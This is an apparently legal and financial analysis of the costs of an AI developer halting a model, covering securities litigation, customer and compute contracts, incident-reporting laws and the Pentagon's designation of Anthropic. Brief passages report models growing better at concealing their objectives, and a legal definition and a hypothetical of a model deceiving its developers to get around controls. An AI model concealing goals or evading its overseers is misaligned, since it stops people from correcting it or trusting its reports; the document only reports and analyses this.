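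Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Courts care more about whether a warning is specific and current than about its length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. It added that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. After these warnings, an investor would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the possibility of a dangerous model.

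The clearest passage on withholding models is the founders' letter, which describes the revenue the company gave up over Mythos Preview. The cover also mentions the balancing requirement. Other parts apparently conflict with this. In Mowshowitz's summary of the October filing, Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reads the filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

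Five weeks after that filing, Anthropic announced the training delay on its own. A plaintiff could call this a contradiction and add that Amodei described six weeks as a "very substantial" time, as AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) reports. But under section 11, a court would examine the final registration statement as it stood when it took effect, shortly before trading began on 19 November. If the company had already decided on the delay by then and left it out, a buyer would have an argument. If it decided later, the prospectus was not false merely because plans changed. Anthropic could point out that Amodei presented the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa* (2026).

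The offering price is a more immediate obstacle to recovery under section 11. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in an offering that raised $81 billion, according to AP's report on the training delay. Section 11 damages start from the price the investor paid, or from the offering price if that is lower. An investor who bought at $102 and still held the shares when they were worth $90 would recover nothing, because $90 is above the $83 offering price.

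Buyers must also show that their own shares came from the registered offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). That becomes difficult once other shares enter the market. In a 2005 case, a federal appeals court rejected claims by investors who could show a more than 99% probability that they held at least one registered share. Up to 303 million previously restricted Anthropic securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), so people who buy on the exchange after that date may have to rely on Rule 10b-5.

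Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A frank prospectus weakens an investor's claim that the company concealed a danger, but it also helps an injured person prove that the company knew about it.

### Vioxx, Zillow and Cruise

#### Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

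On 30 September 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller with annual sales of about $2.5 billion, after a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell about 27% that day, erasing roughly $27 billion of market value. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an AI halt, because Merck voluntarily stopped selling a very profitable product for safety reasons.

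Investors had already sued Merck in November 2003, almost a year before it withdrew Vioxx. Their complaint concerned a study from 2000, in which about four in 1,000 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with one in 1,000 on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck had suggested that naproxen protected the heart. The investors alleged that the company did not believe this and had misled them about the drug's safety. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that they had not sued too late, and in 2016 Merck agreed to pay $830 million plus about $232 million for legal fees and expenses.

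Merck's securities settlement total was about 4% of the market value the company lost on the day it withdrew Vioxx. Because a settlement is a compromise, that percentage does not measure how much any false statements had inflated the share price. But the payment resolved claims about what Merck had told investors before it stopped selling the drug. If Merck had kept selling Vioxx to protect its share price, more patients would have been injured, adding to a product liability bill that reached $4.85 billion in its main settlement.

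#### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, bought houses at prices its algorithms helped to set, then repaired and resold them. On 18 October 2021 it stopped signing new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations and closings, and its shares fell about 9%. On 2 November it announced that it would close the house-buying business because it could not forecast house prices well enough, and it wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million. The shares fell about 25% the next day.

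Zillow's halt was for commercial reasons, not safety. Investors sued, alleging that the company had earlier overstated how well its pricing model could forecast. Cohen Milstein reported in March 2025 that a judge had recently certified the case as a class action and that a derivative suit made similar allegations. Certification lets investors sue together but does not establish that Zillow misled them.

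The two announcements show why the stated reason for a pause matters. A backlog sounds temporary, whereas a pricing model that does not work raises doubts about the whole business. If an AI developer started with a short pause and blamed it on a shortage of computers when the real reason was a failed safety test, it would be making a false statement during the halt itself.

#### General Motors and Cruise

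On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The state's motor vehicle department said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. The suspension forced Cruise to stop its driverless cars in California, and on 26 October it voluntarily stopped them in the rest of the country.

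General Motors' shares fell only about 2% on the day of the suspension. Cruise was losing money and made up a small part of the company, and General Motors withdrew its profit forecast the same day because of a strike. Investors sued anyway, alleging that the companies had exaggerated how well the cars could drive themselves. A federal judge in Michigan narrowed the case in 2025. In a separate criminal case, Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had given federal regulators a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

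Cruise's account of the accident hurt the company more than its decision to take the cars off the road. In all three cases, investors' main allegations were about what the companies had said about their products. Stopping the product made the loss visible, and in Cruise's case it probably reduced the chance of another injury.

### The market reaction of 30 November 2026

When Anthropic announced its training delay, its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening, according to Nolan, and closed 15.9% higher, according to AP. The closing price was about $14.60 a share above Friday's close of $91.88.

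The rise in the share price doesn't show that investors reward caution, because other events could have contributed to it. AI shares were recovering from a steep fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reports that Alphabet rose 7.35% after an investment bank praised its latest model, and Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) reports that an index of chip makers was up 3.6% that afternoon. Anthropic was also due to join a widely followed MSCI share index the next day, and funds that track an index have to buy its members. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's shares had gained about 11% on Friday and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. Nolan also reports unconfirmed rumours over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

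An event study could subtract the general rise in technology shares, but it would also require an estimate of how much Anthropic's shares normally move in a day. They had traded for only six days before the announcement, and in that time they had fallen below $83 and climbed back. A 15.9% jump is large for an established company, but it is much harder to interpret when the trading history is this short.

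Even if the delay did cause part of the rise, it would be weak evidence of how investors would react to a halt like the invented company's, which withdraws the main product for 90 days. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it gave up no current revenue, and investors may simply have welcomed better security.

Shareholders who sold before a price rise may still be able to sue, because Rule 10b-5 protects sellers as well as buyers. The plaintiffs in *Basic* sold their shares after the company falsely denied that it was discussing a merger, and they missed the higher price that followed. Someone who sold Anthropic shares on Friday missed the $14.60 gain, but would need to identify a comparable false statement by the company, because its silence about the delay would not be enough.

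## Contract claims by customers, suppliers and investors

A customer or supplier has to show only that the company broke a contractual promise, whereas investors who sue over a fall in the share price must show that it misled them. A good reason for breaking the promise is usually no defence. The business judgment rule does not protect the company from these contract claims, because it concerns what directors owe their own company and its stockholders. The main questions are whether the contract allowed the company to stop and, if not, how much it must pay.

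### What developers promise business customers

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses that use Claude, either side may end the agreement for any reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. Anthropic may suspend service immediately on narrower grounds, such as a legal prohibition, a customer's breach of its usage rules, or a "risk to or attack on any of the Services". It must then make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and restore access, but it accepts no liability for losses the suspension causes.

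The "risk" wording clearly covers a halt made because hackers are about to steal the model, since that is a risk to the service. It fits less well if strangers are using the model to break into hospitals, because the service is working as usual and the risk is to someone else. Anthropic could argue that the lawsuits and government orders likely to follow are also risks to the service. A customer who had followed every rule could reasonably dispute this, and if an arbitrator agreed with the customer, Anthropic could be liable for the 30 days of notice it had not given.

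OpenAI's *Business Terms* are broader. A version that still applies to the since-renamed ChatGPT Team plan lets OpenAI suspend access or end the contract to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to itself, the service or any third party, which plainly covers the hospitals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop for safety | Risk to the service, or misuse by that customer | Credible risk of harm to anyone |
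| Ending the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | Only by declining to renew a subscription, with 30 days' notice |
| Refund after a safety stop | No promise of one | Payments are non-refundable, with exceptions that do not cover a safety stop |
| Losses the customer cannot claim | Indirect losses, lost profits, the cost of a replacement service | Indirect losses, including lost profits |
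| Ceiling on damages | Fees from the previous 12 months | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Ceiling does not apply to | Promises to cover certain third-party claims | Those promises, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

Neither set of terms contains a promise to keep a particular model on sale. Anthropic has offered, in its developer documentation, at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and a customer might argue that this is part of the contract. But the notice period suits routine replacements better than emergencies.

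Some customers also hold prepaid usage credits, which OpenAI sells under its *Service credit terms* (2026). OpenAI has usually made these credits non-refundable and let them expire after a year, so a 90-day halt could use up a quarter of their life. In cloud contracts, "service credit" can also mean a discount on a later bill after an outage. Suppliers often make that discount the customer's only remedy, but it is worth little while the product is unavailable.

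### Why an order excuses a halt and a choice usually does not

A force majeure clause excuses a party that cannot perform because of events outside its control, such as a war or a flood. Anthropic's terms include a short one. A government order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 normally counts as such an event, but a board's own vote to halt a product does not, because the board controls that decision.

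Without such a clause, American courts may still excuse a party whose performance has become impracticable. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of the case law, the cause must be an event that both sides assumed would not happen and was not the party's own fault. Section 264 treats compliance with a government order as such an event.

The most useful passage for a developer that chose to halt is an official comment on section 261. Under that comment, performance can be impracticable if it would put people, including those outside the contract, at a risk of injury out of proportion to what performance would achieve. A model that helps amateurs make a pathogen might meet that test. But the customer would argue that the danger was the developer's own fault, because the developer built the model. The developer would also have to show that both sides had assumed no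 such danger would arise. Anthropic would find that difficult because its prospectus contains tens of thousands of words on risk.

A clause permitting suspension for safety avoids this argument, because a developer that relies on it is using a contractual right and has no breach to excuse. The developer must still use that right honestly, so the clause would not protect it if it cited safety to get rid of an unprofitable customer.

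### A customer that pays $20 million a year

Suppose a software business pays the invented company $20 million a year in advance, under a contract that limits liability to twelve months' fees. The company then withdraws its model for 90 days. The fees for that period are:

$20 million × 90 ÷ 365 = $4.9 million

The customer also spends an extra $3 million on a rival's model and loses $15 million in profit because its own product works badly in the meantime. Its total loss is $22.9 million.

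| What the contract limits | Most the customer could recover |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $22.9 million, if the lost profit was foreseeable |
| Only the total, at twelve months' fees | $20 million |
| The total, and indirect losses such as lost profits | About $7.9 million |
| The total, lost profits and the cost of a replacement | $4.9 million |
| As above, with a valid safety suspension and no promise of a refund | Possibly nothing |

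The exclusions therefore matter more than the $20 million ceiling. A customer this large would normally negotiate and ask for at least a refund for unused service. The ceiling can also be much lower for a customer that pays monthly, because one that joined two months before the halt would have paid only $3.3 million.

A customer might argue that the liability limits don't apply because the company stopped on purpose. New York's highest court rejected a similar argument in *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), where a software supplier had abandoned a contract to save money. The court held that the contract's exception for "willful acts" covered attempts to harm the customer, but not every deliberate breach. California law governs Anthropic's standard contract outside Europe. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that companies can limit their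 liability for an ordinary breach of contract but not for wilful injury, and withdrawing a model to protect the public is very different from trying to injure a customer.

### Why computing suppliers may be the larger burden

Over the same 90 days, the hypothetical company owes $300 million for computing, about what it would refund to 60 customers of that size.

Many customers would have no refund to claim because they pay only for what they use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. If the invented company had the same mix, it would lose $900 million in revenue but refund at most about $180 million, excluding any prepaid balances.

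A supplier's claim is also much easier to prove. A customer has to show a loss and overcome the contract's exclusions, while a supplier with a take-or-pay contract can claim a fixed sum. American pipeline companies challenged such contracts in the 1980s, when they had promised to pay for more natural gas than they could sell. One argued that the payments were an unlawful penalty, but in *Universal Resources v. Panhandle Eastern* (1987) a federal appeals court held that paying for gas without taking it was another way to perform the contract. Many gas producers still settled for a fraction of what they were owed, so a supplier that wants to keep the AI company's business may negotiate.

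Even a company ordered to stop selling a model would usually still owe its computing bill, because the order does not prevent it from renting computers and force majeure clauses often exclude payment obligations.

#### The size of Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic had signed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments by its 10 November filing, mostly for computing, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, an average of $17.4 billion every 90 days. The total includes $125.2 billion in rent for data centres that partners will run for Anthropic, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

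The amounts below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the problem |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
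| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to mid-2033 | If Microsoft does the same; also for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The SpaceXAI contracts are the most flexible, but they require 90 days' notice, so leaving them would not reduce Anthropic's payments during a 90-day halt. At the expected full rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion over the notice period.

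Anthropic may still be able to meet its minimum spending commitments to Google and Amazon if it halts a product. It must pay for any shortfall, but if the contracts measure spending over the whole term, it could spend less during the halt and catch up in later years. Monthly minimums would not allow this.

Withdrawing a product also leaves only some of a company's machines idle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion answering customers' requests, according to Kahn, while Zinner's figures put its computing costs at about $9 billion. Much of the rest presumably went on research, which could continue. Delaying training would free more machines, though Anthropic could use some of them to serve customers.

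Anthropic could afford a 90-day halt. Sean counts $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit at the end of September, before the share sale. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei has said the company plans its computing around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. That margin would also help fund a halt. Permanently losing customers is the greater danger, because the commitments run to 2045 and Anthropic has told investors that it must increase revenue quickly to meet them.

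To reduce that danger, Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts for multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet earned, according to Kahn. But a customer that commits for years will want a firmer promise of supply in return, which would make a halt more expensive.

### Cloud resellers and government agencies

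Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). A business that buys a model this way may have a contract with the cloud company, the developer or both. If it sues the cloud company, the cloud company can seek to recover the money from the developer under the agreement between them. A large reseller can negotiate better terms than an ordinary customer, so the standard cap on damages may not apply.

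A reseller may also run the model on its own computers. The developer then needs a contractual right to make the reseller switch the model off. Without that right, about half the developer's sales could continue after its board voted for a halt.

Government agencies often get better terms than private businesses. Through the government reseller Carahsoft, OpenAI offers agencies a partial refund for unused service if it discontinues something they have paid for. If an update makes the service materially less useful, the agency has five business days after the notice to decide whether to leave. It is unclear whether a temporary halt counts as discontinuing a service.

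Federal contracts for commercial products normally excuse delays beyond the supplier's control, such as those caused by acts of the government. If a supplier decides to stop, the agency may end the contract for cause and claim the extra cost of a replacement.

### Subscribers

A subscriber who has paid $240 for a year loses about $59 of service in a 90-day halt. Few people would sue for that, but a million subscribers would together lose $59 million. OpenAI's consumer terms have promised notice and a refund of unused payments if it discontinues a service. According to ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability*, a page on a site that tracks such terms, OpenAI limits its liability to consumers to $100 or the past 12 months' payments, whichever is more. ConductAtlas' *Aggregate Liability Cap at Six-Month Fees or $100* lists a lower cap for Anthropic. That cap probably applies to consumers, since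 Anthropic's business terms use 12 months.

Consumer-protection law can give customers claims that their contract does not. A company that keeps charging subscribers during a halt, or sells annual plans after its board has voted to stop, risks claims that it misled them. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce an arbitration clause that took away consumers' right to seek an order protecting the public. European consumers can claim a price reduction if a company fails to supply a digital service as agreed, and courts there may ignore unfair limits on liability. Subscribers who believe competitors agreed to stop together would sue under antitrust law instead.

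The cheapest defence is to stop billing on the first day and refund the unused period without waiting for people to ask.

### Lenders and investors

Financing agreements may make funding conditional on revenue or other milestones. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but may defer part of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets, as Zinner explains. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on computing milestones. If a halt caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target, it would not owe Google damages for missing it, but Google could defer part of the money at a time when Anthropic might need it.

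Suppose the invented company has a $400 million credit line that it can use only while its revenue over the previous 12 months is at least $3.2 billion. Its revenue is normally $3.6 billion a year. If it halts the model from January to March, the 12-month figure falls to $3.0 billion at the end of February and $2.7 billion at the end of March. Even if every customer returns in April, the company cannot use the credit line for a year, from the end of February until the end of the next February.

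The consequences are worse if the company has promised to reach a revenue figure, because missing it is a breach. A lender may then be able to demand early repayment, and an investor may claim damages. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes from Anthropic instead of cash for chip rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the higher rate adds at least $40 million a year. A halt would lead to the higher rate only if it caused Anthropic to break the agreement.

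Suppliers can also use shares to protect themselves. According to *What the Next Billion Costs* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the cloud company Akamai gave Anthropic the right to buy its stock in connection with a computing deal, but can take shares back if Anthropic does not pay what it committed.

### Why directors rarely pay, and when a board may choose to breach

A director who votes for a halt does not become a party to the company's contracts, so the company is liable for any breach. Customers sometimes accuse directors of wrongfully interfering with a contract, but courts generally reject that claim if the directors were acting for the company. A director who wanted to help a rival could lose that protection, as could one who committed fraud by telling a customer that the model would stay available, knowing that the board had decided to withdraw it.

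A stockholder could sue the directors for exposing the company to damages, but the suit would be another challenge to a business decision. Delaware's rule against knowingly breaking the law for profit does not cover an ordinary breach of contract. In *Frederick Hsu Living Trust v. ODN Holding* (2017), Laster reasoned that a board may break a contract and pay damages if that leaves the company better off.

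Suppose the invented company has no right to suspend service, and its customers would win $60 million on top of their refunds. The halt would then cost $600 million instead of $540 million. If an accident would cost $40 billion, the halt would have to reduce its probability by 1.5 percentage points to break even, up from 1.35. A difference this small should seldom change the board's decision. A customer could also ask a court to order the company to keep the model running, but judges rarely grant such orders when money would be adequate compensation, and they would hesitate to order the supply of something dangerous.

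### Clauses that would make a halt cheaper

A developer can negotiate for the right to halt before it needs to, although the other side will want something for it.

| Clause | Agreed with | What the other side might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The company may suspend a model that it reasonably believes could seriously harm anyone | Customers | A refund for each lost day, and the right to leave after 30 days |
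| The company may supply an older or weaker model instead | Customers | A lower price and a minimum standard |
| The reseller must switch the model off when told to | Cloud resellers | Compensation for its own customers' claims |
| The company may postpone 90 days of minimum payments | Computing suppliers | Interest, a deposit or a longer contract |
| The company may sublet idle machines | Computing suppliers | A say over who uses them |
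| Revenue tests ignore the months of a safety halt | Lenders and investors | A limit on the number of months, and confirmation from an outside evaluator |

Postponing the invented company's $300 million computing bill for a year would cost $27 million at 9% interest. The company would still owe the full bill, but could pay it after its revenue returned. Suppliers that have borrowed to build data centres may refuse, because their own lenders expect regular payments. Some already want a financially stronger company to guarantee a tenant's payments. Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*).

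Short contracts also buy flexibility, but they are expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term computing at prices well above those of its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company named this as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic was short of computing capacity at the time, so the figure does not show what a right to pause would cost in a calmer market.

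### The 90-day funding test

Sharma proposes that, before approving a launch, a board ask the finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes customers, and how its cash, forecasts and pay would change. Sharma calls the 90 days a stress test, not a universal standard. The aim is to learn whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis.

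A delayed launch is the milder case, so the invented company should also test a withdrawal. If salaries and other fixed costs are $60 million a month, it would need:

| Payment | Over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Computing | $300 million |
| Salaries and other fixed costs | $180 million |
| Refunds | $180 million |
| Total | $660 million |

If the company refunds customers promptly, its $500 million in cash runs out at the end of February, just as it fails the revenue test and loses access to the $400 million credit line. It is then $160 million short in March, whereas with the credit line it would have $240 million to spare. The directors would be under heavy pressure to put the model back on sale before the engineers had finished.

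A finance chief who discovers this before the launch can raise more cash or renegotiate the revenue test while lenders are still eager to deal. The exercise also gives the board a written estimate of what a halt would cost. If the directors later have to decide within hours, they will already have that estimate to consider, when a stockholder could otherwise accuse them of ignoring the cost.

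## Government penalties and antitrust claims

No American law appears to penalise a developer merely for ceasing to sell an AI model, but officials can make a refusal to supply expensive in other ways. A halt that is lawful for a company acting alone may also be illegal if it agrees with competitors that they will all stop.

### Laws that might restrict a halt

In some industries, a company must get approval or give notice before it ends a product or service. A telephone company generally needs the Federal Communications Commission's approval to end a service. A maker of life-supporting drugs must tell the Food and Drug Administration before it discontinues one, six months ahead if it can. No comparable rule covers AI models. Since January 2025, European banks have had to plan for the loss of important technology suppliers, but that duty falls on the banks, so a developer does not breach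 it by withdrawing a model.

Layoff-notice law matters only if the company sends staff home. Under the federal WARN Act, employers with at least 100 workers must give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but a temporary layoff counts only if it lasts more than six months. California's version has no such minimum. In 2017 a state appeals court applied it to a shipyard that had sent about 90 workers home for a few weeks. If the invented company were in California and laid off, without notice, 200 engineers who each earned $200,000 a year, it could owe them up to 60 days' pay, or about $6.6 million in total. It can avoid this liability by keeping them at work repairing the model.

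If a company wilfully fails to perform a defence contract, agencies can use the contract's remedies and also exclude the company from new federal work, usually for up to three years. Procurement rules allow exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish, which should help a company that explained the danger and helped the agency switch to another supplier.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a law against halting a product. It lets the president require companies to accept orders for the national defence and fill them ahead of other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress grants these powers for limited periods, so a company that receives such an order should first check that they are still in force.

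In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War), threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions on military use. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the threat in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth chose a different penalty instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed him to force the company to comply.

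It is also unclear how far the Act reaches a halted model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse an order for something it does not supply or makes only for its own use. If it has sold some of an own-use item in the past two years, however, it must fill orders up to the amount it sold. A developer that has kept a new model entirely in-house therefore has a good reason to refuse, while one that withdrew its model last month but still uses it internally has a much weaker one. Anthropic could not easily have relied on the own-use rule for Mythos Preview, because it was offering the model to its Project Glasswing partners for a fee.

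### Incident reports

A developer does not have to report a halt as such, but the law may require it to report the event that led to the halt. Regulators can fine a company that fails to report such an event.

| Law | Developers it can fine | Deadline for the first report | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Those with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
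| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission has been able to impose these fines on providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. A code of practice signed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sets more precise deadlines for reporting incidents: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

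California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers cases where nobody is hurt but a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A worrying test result is not enough, so Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws would not by itself have required a report.

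Suppose criminals use the hypothetical company's model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies because the hospital cannot provide treatment in time. If the hospital is in Europe and the company has signed the code, the company has ten days to report the death. If the hospital is in California, the company probably does not have to report the death under SB 53, because one death is far below the catastrophic threshold and nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

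Withdrawing the model does not extend the deadline for reporting an incident. If the company discovers a reportable incident on 20 February 2027 and halts the model on 1 March, its report to California is still due by 7 March. Under the EU Act, the report must also cover possible corrective measures, which would include the halt.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. If a company blamed a halt on routine maintenance when its model had deceived its engineers, it would risk one penalty for the false statement and another for failing to report the deception.

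The American fines are small for a large developer. The hypothetical company loses about $6 million a day during a halt, so California's $1 million maximum equals about four hours of losses. The European maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or $108 million on the company's $3.6 billion. None of these laws gives a company a reason to keep a dangerous model on sale, because a developer that keeps selling must report the same incidents and may have more of them.

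### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to supply Claude for two uses, although the company had not withdrawn the product. The government used laws written to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Anthropic had agreed in July 2025 to a two-year defence contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

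On 24 February Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, he relied on two statutes, which is why two courts heard the dispute.

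#### The ruling in California

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond. The first statute, section 3252 of the defence code, concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage military systems. She held that Anthropic did not meet that definition, and that the section did not let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company in their other business.

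The government's conduct had weakened its case, because a government that feared sabotage would presumably have wanted less of the company's software. The day after the designation, the official in charge of the negotiations wrote that a new contract was "very close". Agencies later discussed using Mythos Preview.

In evidence in the case, Anthropic estimated that if the retaliatory measures returned, its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. If a tenth of the invented company's revenue came from such customers, the same percentage loss over the year after a halt would be $180 million to $360 million. After subtracting the costs it would avoid, the company would be $108 million to $216 million worse off, on top of the $540 million that the halt had already cost.

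#### The ruling in Washington

Under the second statute, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes the statute as rarely used and notes that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). They weighed what they called a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v.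 United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorised. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon had already moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models by June, according to Fortune (2026).

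On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

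#### What a halting company could expect

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could extend to a halt. If the Pentagon may exclude a supplier because the supplier might make its next model less useful to the military, the Pentagon could make a similar argument about a supplier that has just shown it will switch a model off. The developer could answer that a halt may not shut down models already running on military systems. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence in California that it cannot access, change or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, so a halt would mainly deprive the military of new versions.

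Lin's ruling would only partly help a company that halts a product. She wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and her First Amendment ruling depended on Anthropic's public criticism of the government. If a board withdrew its model with a two-line notice, the government would have little speech to retaliate against. The company could still argue that officials had exceeded their statutory authority or denied it a hearing.

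Government retaliation is far from certain, however. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, it briefed officials first and gave government partners access. The White House responded by discussing cooperation with the company, even though Anthropic was suing the government at the time. Officials punished Anthropic for refusing the military's terms, not for keeping a product from other customers. A halt that also cut off the Pentagon would be more likely to provoke retaliation.

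### Why a company may halt alone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that decides by itself to stop selling has made no agreement. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a business without a monopoly aim may generally choose whom it deals with. Refusing to deal with anyone is even easier to defend. A halt also tends to help competitors, who gain the company's customers.

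Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits a company from acquiring or keeping a monopoly by improper means. It could apply if a dominant developer used safety as an excuse to exclude a rival. For example, a start-up might build a coding assistant on the developer's model, and the developer might cut it off while still selling its own assistant built on the same model. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains, which had ended a profitable joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. Courts have since read that case narrowly, but a safety halt is still much easier to defend if it also covers the developer's own products.

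### When halts become an agreement

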